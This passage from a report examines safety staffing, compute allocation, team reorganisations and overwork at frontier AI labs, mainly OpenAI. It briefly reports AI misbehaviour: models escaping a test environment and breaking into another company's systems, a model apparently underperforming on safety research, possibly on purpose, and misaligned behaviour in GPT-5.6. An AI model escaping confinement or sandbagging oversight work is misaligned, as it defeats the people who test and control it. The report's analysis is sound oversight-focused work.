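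The number of safety staff is even easier to change, by changing who is counted. In August 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Counting all of them as safety staff would raise Glass.ai's figure from 119 to about 269. Those who went to security arguably belong in the count, because protecting the model's weights is part of safety work. But reliability work mostly keeps a service running and privacy work protects customers' data, and neither tests whether a model would help somebody make a pathogen.

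Anthropic's total workforce has to be inferred from its revenue. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, a reprint from the financial weekly Barron's, gives revenue per employee of $6.6 million over twelve months and total revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026. These figures imply at least 5,000 employees. That is surprisingly many, because subtracting OpenAI's 4,500 people and the roughly 4,000 that Olson gives for DeepMind from her total of 11,000 leaves only about 2,500 for Anthropic and xAI together. Either Anthropic grew very quickly after March or Olson's total was too low, in which case the true share of safety staff was lower than 3.4%.

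| Lab and definition | Safety staff | Workforce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as listed in the 2025 field count | 25 | 4,500 | 0.6% |
| OpenAI, Kolter's figure | 200 | 4,500 | 4.4% |
| OpenAI, Kolter's figure after the planned hiring | 200 | 8,000 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, the same with 150 engineers moved to security | 350 | 8,000 | 4.4% |
| Anthropic, Glass.ai's figure | 119 | 5,000 | 2.4% |
| Anthropic, Glass.ai's figure plus the 150 engineers | 269 | 5,000 | 5.4% |

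The inputs come from different months, so the table indicates the size of the swings but should not be used to rank the two companies. The fourth row is hypothetical. If OpenAI copied Anthropic's move and counted the engineers, its share would return to 4.4% without adding anyone to alignment or evaluation.

Even an agreed percentage would be hard to judge, because nobody has established how many safety staff a lab needs. Olson calls the investment in safety roles a "rounding error" compared with the money spent on making models more powerful. But she also says that a core team of about a dozen people, out of DeepMind's 4,000, did most of the work on protein folding that won Hassabis a Nobel Prize. She meant this as an example of a small project that drew a lot of praise, but it also suggests that a few researchers can solve an important problem.

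That defence works better for research than for evaluation and safeguards, where the workload grows with the business. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), the number of customers who bring Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months. According to Mint's account of the prospectus, Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service. On $33 billion, that is around $2 billion that its investigators would ideally have caught. Many of the offenders were probably rival labs training their own models on Claude's answers, which is more a commercial problem than a safety one, but the same kind of staff has to find them.

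### Computing power

Safety researchers also need computing power to train models when testing new methods, run a model thousands of times to look for rare bad behaviour, and analyse its internal computations. A well-paid team that can't get computing time can do little of this, so headcount may overstate how much a company puts into safety.

OpenAI made the best-known pledge of resources for safety work in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the next four years. The team's task was to find out how to align AI systems much more intelligent than people.

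Accounts of the pledge, including Olson's, often shorten it to 20% of OpenAI's computing power, which would have been a much larger commitment. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023. The pledge would then be worth 20 units, or 5 a year if the company spread it evenly over four years. If the total available doubled every year, from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth, the team's share would fall from 5% to about 0.6%. OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving safety research a shrinking share of its computing power.

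Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team, that its computing allocation never came close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more processors. Leike had resigned that month and written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike's statement supports the unnamed sources on the shortage, but he gave no percentage, and OpenAI has not published its own figure for what the team received.

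No frontier lab is known to publish the share of its computing spending that goes to safety. News reports on Anthropic's prospectus come closest, because they give the total. The Indian Express puts the company's computing and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, but gives no separate amount for safety. One per cent of the 2026 figure would be about $90 million in six months, so even a small change in the share would pay for a lot of research.

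Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has a reason to present itself this way, since investors may not welcome spending on safety, so Anthropic's actual spending could be higher than the filing's tone suggests. The filing also mentions that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, and a safety budget would not include the cost of that delay.

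If a lab published the share of its computing power that goes to safety, the figure would also depend on what it counted as safety. The filters on a deployed model, for example, use computing power whenever a customer sends a request. If the lab counted them, its safety computing would rise with sales even if its safety researchers got no more computing power.

### What limits hiring

The supply of experienced people is one limit on safety hiring. To keep its safety share at 4.4% while growing to 8,000 employees, OpenAI would need about 356 safety staff, 156 more than Kolter counted. Those 156 people would equal a quarter of all technical safety researchers in the 2025 field count. That count had been growing by about 21% a year, while OpenAI plans to grow its workforce by 78%.

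OpenAI could hire some of the 156 from outside that small group. Engineers who build filters can come from ordinary software jobs, and investigators can come from banks or social media firms. Alignment research and the design of dangerous-capability tests are harder to staff quickly, because few people have done either for long and newcomers need someone experienced to guide them. The Financial Times' sources said the new employees would mostly work in product development, engineering, research and sales. Some of the engineers and researchers may join safety teams, but the sources did not describe safety as a priority for the expansion.

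Labs also hire from one another. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, described companies trying to keep elite AI researchers with "sky-high pay and strict noncompetes". A noncompete bars a departing employee from working for a rival for a set period. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, doesn't enforce noncompetes, but Britain, where DeepMind is based, can. A safety researcher who moves between labs adds to the new employer's headcount without increasing the total number of people in the field. If a noncompete delays the move, the field loses months of that person's work.

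Inside a lab, safety teams compete with capability teams for people with the same skills. Someone who can train a model to express uncertainty can usually also train it to write better code, which brings in revenue sooner. High pay for those skills also makes it harder for universities, charities and government institutes to keep their own safety researchers, who might check the labs' work from outside.

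A shortage of money is a weaker explanation, because a company with revenue of $6.6 million per employee can afford another hundred researchers, even expensive ones. Priorities explain more, at least at xAI, which had hundreds of "AI tutors" labelling Grok's output while its safety team had two or three members. In January 2026, Grok produced a wave of sexualised images of real women, and regulators opened investigations. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI afterwards pushed to recruit for the safety team and advertised new safety jobs. Tutors are easier to find than safety researchers, so the comparison is not exact, but xAI evidently could have started looking earlier.

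### Automated alignment research

OpenAI intended the Superalignment team to overcome the shortage of researchers by building an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. The company would then run many copies of it. The 20% pledge was central to this plan because computing power would eventually replace most of the staff.

AI systems have since taken over much of the programming at the labs. According to the figures in Mint, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic published these figures itself while it was selling shares. Code is also an imperfect measure of research, since a model can write a lot of it for an experiment not worth running. Even so, a safety team of 100 can probably attempt many more experiments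 in 2026 than in 2024, and comparing headcounts across those years misses this increase.

This doesn't mean that safety research is catching up. Capability teams use the same tools, and their work may be easier to automate. It is much harder to measure whether a training method has made a model honest than whether a change has made it faster, because a model can pass a flawed test without becoming more honest. People would also have to check a model's safety research, since a misaligned model might do it badly on purpose. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, a newsletter of November 2026, mentions a finding that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, underperforms on safety research tasks. If that holds for other models, automation will widen the gap between capability and safety research, whether the cause is lack of ability or deliberate underperformance.

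Automation also makes the split of computing power more important than the split of staff. In a hypothetical lab with 100 safety researchers and 2,000 capability researchers, safety makes up 4.8% of the people. If each safety researcher has enough computing power to direct 10 AI agents and each capability researcher has enough for 100, safety has 1,000 of the lab's 201,000 agents, or 0.5%. An outsider who saw only the headcount would overestimate safety's share of the effort almost tenfold.

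### What a comparable disclosure would contain

The labs could answer most of these questions with information they already hold. Listed companies in the United States have to describe their workforce in annual reports where it is material to the business, and the rule will apply to Anthropic from its first annual report as a listed company. It does not require a separate figure for safety. A useful one would include:

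- **Staff by function:** full-time equivalents in alignment, dangerous-capability evaluation, safeguards, information security and policy, with contractors listed separately. Readers could then add up the groups that they consider relevant.
- **Total workforce on the same date:** the previous year's figures should follow the same definitions, so that relabelled jobs do not look like new ones.
- **Divided roles:** an estimate of the time that other employees spend on safety. Anthropic says its safety work is spread across its teams, and this would let it show how much that adds.
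- **Computing power:** the share of research computing that went to safety projects, separate from the computing that runs filters for customers. It should cover what the teams used during the year, since the Superalignment pledge was a promise about the future.
- **Movement of staff:** hires, departures and transfers between safety and other teams.

An outside auditor would need to check the classification, because a company that chooses its own categories can put most of its engineers under "safeguards". The labs may object that rivals could infer their research plans from the computing figures. They could reduce this risk by publishing percentages a year late, which would hide the size of any current project but still show whether safety's share was growing or shrinking.

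## Where do safety teams sit, and what happens when they are merged or dissolved?

Equally large safety staffs can have very different amounts of influence at different labs. Much depends on whom they report to and whether anyone has to listen to them before a launch. Most of the evidence is about OpenAI, because it has repeatedly and publicly reorganised its safety teams.

### Separate and embedded teams

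A lab can put its safety staff in a separate team whose head reports to top management and has a say over each release. Alternatively, it can place them within the research and product teams, where they answer to the same managers as the people who train and sell the model.

The main argument for a separate safety team is independence. Suppose an evaluator finds, a week before a launch, that the model gives real help with a pathogen. If her manager's goal is to launch on time, reporting the finding means asking the person who decides her pay to miss his goal. The head of a separate team doesn't have that goal. The nuclear safety panel that defined safety culture wanted an independent internal unit for this kind of checking.

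A separate team can also identify risks that specialists see only in part. One specialist may find that a model can break into a well-defended network, while another finds that it sometimes ignores the limits of its task. Each result might be tolerable alone, but a model with both traits could break out of the company's own systems, and someone has to see both results to notice this. Having a separate team also makes it clearer who is answerable if nobody notices.

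The case for embedding safety researchers in training teams rests on timing and access. By the time a separate team receives a nearly finished model, changing the data or the training method would be expensive. A safety researcher who sits with the training team can object to a reward that encourages cheating before the model has spent a month learning from it. She also sees the failed experiments and early checkpoints that might explain an odd test result, which an evaluator from another department would have to request. Having a separate safety department may also lead other staff to think of safety as that department's responsibility rather than their own.

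Managers can keep a separate safety team at a distance and tell it about decisions too late. If safety staff are embedded in product teams, product work can gradually take over their time without any announcement that an outsider would notice. A lab can combine the two designs by embedding the people who build safeguards and keeping a small independent group to review the results.

A safety team's power to stop a launch probably matters more than its position on the organisation chart. A separate team that can only advise is easier to overrule than an embedded one that must sign off each release. OpenAI's safety staff have an advisory role. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews test results and recommends safeguards, the chief executive or someone he designates decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision. OpenAI's safety teams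 therefore had no formal veto to lose in its later reorganisations.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

| Team | Dates | Remit | Leaders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Aligning AI much more intelligent than people | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Both leaders left; OpenAI dissolved the team |
| AGI Readiness | To October 2024 | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Miles Brundage | Brundage resigned; other departments absorbed the team |
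| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Promoting OpenAI's mission to staff and the public | Joshua Achiam | Its seven employees moved to other teams |
| Preparedness | From October 2023 | Assessing catastrophic risks and planning safeguards | Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Dylan Scandinaro | In dispute since August 2026 |
| Safety systems | Merged with research in July 2026 | Guardrails and evaluations | Lilian Weng, Johannes Heidecke, Saachi Jain (interim) | Continues under a research executive |

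Superalignment was a research team, best known for the computing power that OpenAI promised it. Leike was also OpenAI's head of alignment (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*), so his resignation left a gap outside the team too. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024. Alignment work continued after the team ended, and Kolter still listed alignment among OpenAI's safety groups when he testified in 2026.

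The AGI Readiness team had a broader and vaguer job. Its leader, Brundage, resigned after more than six years at OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that part of the team's work passed to Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, but Brundage did not say where the other staff would go.

Altman had announced Mission Alignment a month earlier, on the day his chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said she was leaving. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported its closure. Data Phoenix, a newsletter, described the team's main task as communicating the mission to employees and the public, though it was also supposed to check that OpenAI's internal operations were consistent with that mission. Achiam became "chief futurist", a post for studying how AI will change the world, and told colleagues in July 2026 that he was leaving. Despite its name, the team did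 not do technical alignment research, so its closure is little evidence of how well OpenAI tests its models.

Preparedness is the team closest to the release decision. Its first leader was Mądry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning without telling the public. A former senior employee told Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan ran the team day to day.

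By April 2025 Quiñonero Candela had also left the post to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms, and had chosen Sandhini Agarwal to chair it. The spokesperson added that several teams now shared the preparedness work. This statement came more than a year before the dispute over whether OpenAI had broken up the Preparedness team.

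The next publicly known head, Scandinaro, arrived from Anthropic in February 2026, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, and held the post for about six months. None of the three leaders lasted a year, and there was no publicly known head for roughly ten months between the second and the third. This matters because somebody has to remember and carry out the promises in a frontier safety framework. Although OpenAI had a separate team on paper, one former employee told Obsolete that even from inside the company they could never really tell what it had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises or who was working on them.

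### The merger of July 2026

In the second week of July 2026, Heidecke told staff that he was leaving. He had run safety systems since 2024, and *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) lists model alignment and the preparedness evaluations among his responsibilities. His departure followed a reorganisation, which *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) described in *WIRED* from an internal memo. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been head of alignment and a vice-president of research, became vice-president of research and safety. Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to her.

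Chen said OpenAI was integrating its safety staff because it was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which had made safety work harder than ever to coordinate. In a statement to *WIRED*, he said integration would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This is the standard case for embedding, and it addresses a real problem, because an embedded team can start testing sooner.

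However, a faster cycle makes it more tempting to skip a test, and independence is most useful when that temptation is strong. Glaese is now responsible for research progress as well as safety. If the two conflict, she can decide between them herself, and the executives above her may never hear about it. Much therefore depends on her judgement. Her background in alignment counts in the new structure's favour, but her successor may not share it.

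Stan counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. The company was also losing people who knew how the old arrangement worked. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Agarwal left in July and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August. Axios also cites *WIRED*, which called the simultaneous reorganisation of the alignment teams messy.

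### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its responsibilities among senior people in existing teams, with separate owners for areas such as biological risk and cybersecurity. Only weeks before the reported disbanding, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

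OpenAI denied the *Financial Times* report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told several outlets. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) gives the fullest version of the reply, which lists three areas with their own research leaders: cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. Those leaders all report to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety". The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

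Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, first repeated the newspaper's claim without asking OpenAI for comment. She later added the denial and acknowledged that she should have asked. Her update points out that nobody disputes that the work was divided by subject. Nobody appears to have lost a job over the change either. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to study AI systems that improve themselves, which is close to one of the three areas the spokesperson listed.

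OpenAI and the newspaper disagree about whether the remaining arrangement is still a team. OpenAI says the Preparedness team now consists of three specialist leaders with a common boss. The newspaper says the team no longer exists because it has lost its own head and handed its subjects to other groups. Outsiders could judge between these accounts if OpenAI disclosed whether the three leaders share staff and a budget, and whether they write a joint assessment of each model. Without that information, whether the team was "disbanded" depends mostly on how the word is defined.

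Constantin wrote that no single team now has the whole picture of catastrophic risk, but by OpenAI's account Jain has it, and the Safety Advisory Group is also supposed to look across all the risks. Jain also runs the rest of safety systems, though, while Scandinaro worked only on preparedness. OpenAI probably still has someone who can see the total risk, but has lost someone who could spend nearly all their time thinking about it.

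CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the restructuring. He said that more capable models needed "more robust" safeguards and that the change would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together. His defence fits Chen's memo and makes the reported change look like a continuation of the July merger. The article mistakenly calls AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment the predecessors of Preparedness. Preparedness is older than Mission Alignment, and the three teams did different work.

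Mądry returned to OpenAI in October 2026, five months after leaving the company. He wrote that AI had entered a different phase, in which safety had to become a central priority. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had asked him to work on the pace and implications of AI progress and on how they should shape OpenAI's strategy. This role differs from running evaluations, and OpenAI did not announce that he would replace Jain. On the public evidence, OpenAI's safety leadership therefore consists of Jain, who leads the safety teams, Glaese, who is above her, and Mądry, who works with the chief scientist. OpenAI called Jain "interim" in July and dropped the word in August, without saying whether it had made her appointment permanent.

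### Reporting lines at the other labs

The other companies publish parts of their decision procedures in their safety frameworks, though seldom a full chart of who reports to whom.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer the decision on deploying a more capable model. The officer also had to ensure that the policy had enough resources and handle reports that someone had broken it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, in the post that month. An officer with that standing is hard to ignore, but he has a stake in the research he may have to hold back. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

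Below that level, Anthropic splits safety among several leaders, including Hubinger for alignment science and Olah for interpretability. In 2025 its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, belonged to the policy division under Jack Clark. This put the team outside the chain of command that trains the models, while other safety teams worked inside it.

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 provides for internal councils to review the response when a model approaches a dangerous threshold. These include the AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, and the Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired in 2025 by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who was in charge of responsibility. A committee is harder for one executive to overrule, but it can spread blame so widely that nobody feels answerable. Anca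 Dragan took charge of the lab's AI safety and alignment research in 2024. That April, Google moved its Responsible AI teams from its general research arm into DeepMind to bring them closer to where it builds its models. Chen made much the same argument for OpenAI's merger two years later.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the group that builds generative AI products. The company said they would continue to support responsible AI work across Meta. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, internal and external researchers contribute to the risk assessment, and senior decision-makers review it. The framework does not give a named safety officer the power to stop a release.

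xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 describes a plan to appoint a "risk owner" for each major danger, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. This resembles the division by subject at OpenAI. But an owner needs people to do the testing, and xAI reportedly had only two or three safety staff for most of that year. With so few, it hardly matters whether the team is separate or embedded.

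All these procedures leave the final decision to executives or committees inside the company. Anthropic's 2024 version goes furthest in requiring the agreement of someone whose formal duty is to reduce catastrophic risk, but this check works only if that person is willing to refuse.

### Does dissolving a team reduce safety work?

A company can dissolve a safety team and expand its work elsewhere, or keep a team in name while depriving it of resources, so a closure alone does not show that the company is doing less for safety. Reports of closures often imply that it is. Adnkronos, for example, wrote that the series of closures at OpenAI could hardly be an organisational coincidence. That inference may be right, but more direct evidence would be what the staff did next, whether the company kept publishing thorough evaluations, and whether it still delayed launches when the results were bad.

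#### Where the staff went

The evidence of a loss is strongest for Superalignment. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that about half of OpenAI's AGI safety researchers had left, and he told Fortune that people were "individually giving up" rather than leaving in a coordinated way. His description suggests how a reorganisation can shrink safety work even if nobody is dismissed. Researchers join for a particular project and leader, and when both are gone, some would rather leave than accept a transfer. But not all the departures he counted were from Superalignment, and some people may have left for other reasons.

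The known transfers after the later closures do not establish whether staff kept working on safety. Mission Alignment's seven employees moved to other teams, but a researcher counts as transferred whether the new team works on safety or advertising. Preparedness staff seem to have stayed in related work. Kolter's count shows that OpenAI still had a sizeable safety organisation in 2026, after closing three of these teams, but not whether that organisation had grown or shrunk.

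#### Evaluations

OpenAI's record in spring 2025 gives the critics some support. It had just spread preparedness work across several teams when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need one. Weeks earlier, it had launched its Deep Research tool before publishing the tool's safety report. The *Financial Times* also reported that the company had cut testing time from months to days, a description the spokesperson called not very fair. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the new Preparedness Framework overall but pointed out that OpenAI had dropped an earlier promise to test versions of its models specially trained to do better in risky fields such as biological engineering. Obsolete reported all this within days of learning that Quiñonero Candela had stepped down.

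The timing alone doesn't show that the reorganisation caused any of it. Competition could have produced both the missing reports and the reorganisation. A team with a strong head might have insisted on a report for GPT-4.1, or Altman might have overruled the team.

Evidence from 2026, however, suggests that OpenAI kept looking for catastrophic risks. In July it disclosed that GPT-5.6 showed worrying forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. In September, after the reported end of Preparedness, it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its framework, which it had never assigned before. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that three researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed addressed an open letter to the Safety Advisory Group in October, so that group apparently survived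 as well.

There are reasons for caution here too. Much of Astra's testing may have begun before the July changes, under the people who then left. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for major launches, resigned in early October, so someone else will lead the writing of later reports.

#### Delays

According to Infobae, OpenAI said it had postponed parts of Astra's development and launch while it strengthened and tested its protections. This delay would be surprising if the merger had only made launches easier, but the Hugging Face attack had brought OpenAI under intense outside scrutiny, which might have slowed the company down with or without the merger.

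The attack is also poor evidence for either design. It happened in July during OpenAI's own cybersecurity evaluations, before the date the *Financial Times* gave for the end of Preparedness, so that change can't have caused it. Having a dedicated Preparedness head didn't prevent it either. The merger with research was only days old, too recent to have changed much about how the tests ran.

The reorganisations have done more visible damage to the continuity of safety work than to its quantity. By August 2026 the leaders of Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment had all left OpenAI, as had Heidecke and Agarwal. If Jain or Glaese delayed a launch under the merged structure despite commercial pressure, and no recent scandal had forced the decision, that would be much better evidence that integration works than the Astra delay.

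## How long are the hours, and what do they do to safety work?

When OpenAI merged its safety teams with research in July 2026, it said it was releasing models more often than before. Employees of several labs say this pace means working 70 hours or more a week, and even longer before a launch. Such hours can harm safety work if launches leave too little time for testing, urgent tasks take time away from slow research, or tired people make mistakes.

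### What employees report

On 10 August 2026 the BBC published interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. One, a former technical employee of OpenAI, worked at least 70 hours most weeks before leaving in 2025, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder, not easier* (2026). This person now works at an AI startup, where a normal week is 50 to 60 hours. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also described sprints of extended hours that lasted for weeks before a launch or a major training run.

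TechSpot puts the sprints at more than 90 hours a week. Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency* reports only that some employees had worked more than 90 hours within seven days, which may have been their worst week. Ninety hours is almost 13 hours a day without a day off, which leaves about three hours a day for everything else after eight hours of sleep.

A current and a former Meta employee told the BBC that the company had moved people to AI projects with little warning, which staff called being "drafted". The former employee said that anyone who refused had to quit. People on these teams worked late and at weekends and felt on call the rest of the time. Meta has since reportedly softened the practice. Amin Shali, an engineer who left Google in May 2026, said that the company had moved processors and memory to AI projects and that other internal systems then failed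 more often, which kept engineers up at night. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC, and Meta and Google declined to comment.

A *Wall Street Journal* report of October 2025 gave even higher figures. According to Mint's reprint, *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (2025), top researchers and executives at Silicon Valley's biggest labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week, and several compared it to war. PYMNTS's summary, *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, extended this to whole teams. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) more cautiously described the group as a small circle of sought-after experts, some of whom earn seven figures.

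In a February 2025 memo to the employees working on Gemini, Google's family of AI models, co-founder Sergey Brin wrote that 60 hours a week was "the sweet spot of productivity" and that they should be in the office at least every weekday. Ma (2025), in *Sergey Brin told Google's AI staff that working 60 hours a week*, reports that Brin warned of burnout above 60 hours. He also criticised a small number of people who did the bare minimum, calling them unproductive and "highly demoralizing to everyone else". The memo did not change Google's official policy, which required three days a week in the office and set no 60-hour target.

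Many AI startups have adopted "996", a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 hours. The schedule comes from China's technology industry, where a high court barred employers from requiring it in 2021. Nolan (2025), in *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China's outlawed '996' work model*, described its spread in the San Francisco area. Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #142*, a newsletter for software engineers, thought weeks of 80 hours or more were becoming normal at AI startups. On the radio station KQED, Lora Kelley said that some people in Silicon Valley really worked these hours, while others mostly posted about them to look hard-working.

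No frontier lab is known to publish its employees' hours, so most of the evidence is a few people's estimates of their own weeks. Such estimates tend to be too high. In *The Overestimated Workweek Revisited* (2011), John Robinson and colleagues compared people's estimates with their time diaries and found that those who claimed 75 hours or more overstated their week by about 25 hours. A claimed 90 hours might therefore be 65, which is still a very long week. Axios cites one indicator that does not depend on memory. Ramp, which issues corporate cards, recorded a jump in weekend takeaway orders in San Francisco in 2025. This suggests that more people were working on Saturdays, but it doesn't show how long they stayed or how many of them worked at frontier labs.

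The reports also rarely say whether the people they describe work on safety. One exception is Josh Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic whom the *Journal* featured as one of the overworked researchers. Evaluators and safeguards engineers work on the same launches, so they probably share the long hours beforehand, but nobody has published figures for them.

### Why people work so much

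Competition is the reason people give most often for the long hours. Brin told the Gemini staff that "the final race to AGI is afoot". Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the *Journal* that everyone was working all the time and that there was no "natural stopping point". A launch might be one at an ordinary software company, but at a frontier lab a rival may release something better a few weeks later and set off another sprint.

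Many researchers also believe that the decisive period will be short. Batson said they were trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years". To them, an 80-hour week is a temporary sacrifice, and safety staff may feel this more strongly than anyone. Someone who thinks, as Hubinger does, that AI could kill everyone and that nobody has a plan to prevent it has an unusually strong reason to work long hours. But the race that followed the release of ChatGPT has already lasted four years, longer than many people stay in one job.

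Pay also gives employees a reason to work long hours. Labs pay partly in shares that employees receive over several years, so someone who leaves early gives up part of their pay, and someone who helps the company succeed may become rich. According to PYMNTS, competition for researchers intensified in 2025, when Zuckerberg began offering multimillion-dollar salaries to rivals' staff. An employer that pays someone this much has reason to want as many hours from them as possible. Several of the new millionaires told the *Journal* that they had no time to spend the money.

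People who earn less have to worry about keeping their jobs. The former OpenAI employee described regular "crisis meetings" and "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could end in sudden layoffs.

Some people love the work. Batson called his field "the most interesting scientific question in the world right now". According to Mint, he no longer has time for social media but gets a similar thrill from reading about colleagues' theories and experiments on Anthropic's internal chat.

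### Are the hours a choice?

Many of the researchers who spoke to the *Journal* said they had chosen their hours, even though the pace had worn them down and kept them from family and friends. Sewak said she did not want to leave good ideas unexplored. These people could easily find work elsewhere, and it would be condescending to assume they don't know what they want.

Still, what people choose depends on what their colleagues do and what their managers reward. Brin's memo was only advice, but it came from a founder, and anyone on Gemini who worked 45 hours would have known that he thought this was too little. Where managers compare employees with one another, each person who stays late raises the standard for the rest, so everyone can end up working more than they would like without being ordered to. The drafted employees at Meta had even less choice, because they could not pick their project.

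Outside sprints, the former OpenAI employee worked at least 10 to 20 hours a week less at their next employer, so the hours at OpenAI were probably not just due to temperament. But this is only one person, who may have moved in order to work less.

American employees who want to refuse long hours have little legal support. US federal law sets no limit on weekly hours for anyone aged 16 or over. European Union rules limit the average week to 48 hours including overtime, as Realtid's *AI skulle ge mer fritid* points out. Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, kept the 48-hour limit but lets employees sign a waiver.

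Whether the hours are voluntary matters a great deal for judging an employer but less for safety, because people who choose to work 80 hours a week also get tired.

### Less time to test before a launch

OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024, is the best-documented case of rushed safety testing. In July, *The Washington Post* reported that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks because OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one unnamed person told the newspaper. A member of the Preparedness team confirmed that the tests were compressed into one week but said that was enough time. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for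 its teams.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2024 that safety staff had worked 20-hour days and still had no time to double-check their results. Its sources said a later analysis found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds. OpenAI's system card, published three months after the launch, rated this risk "medium", a level at which the company's rules allowed release. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the sources had a stricter standard in mind.

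The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that testing time at OpenAI had shrunk from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the tests. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model that was about to be released. They had six months to test GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, and one of them said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Heidecke, who then ran safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

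The company has a point about automation, since a set of questions that once took people weeks to run and grade may now take a night. GPT-4 is also a generous baseline for testing time, because OpenAI had finished training it before ChatGPT started the race. But an automated test finds only what its designers thought to look for, so it might well miss a danger that took experts two months of exploration to find.

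Overtime can replace only some of the lost time. A test that needs 80 hours of one person's work takes two ordinary weeks, or about six days at 13 hours a day. But longer hours do not speed up recruiting a comparison group of biologists or training a special version of the model for a test. Staff on a six-day schedule also have no time to repeat a test that gives a strange result.

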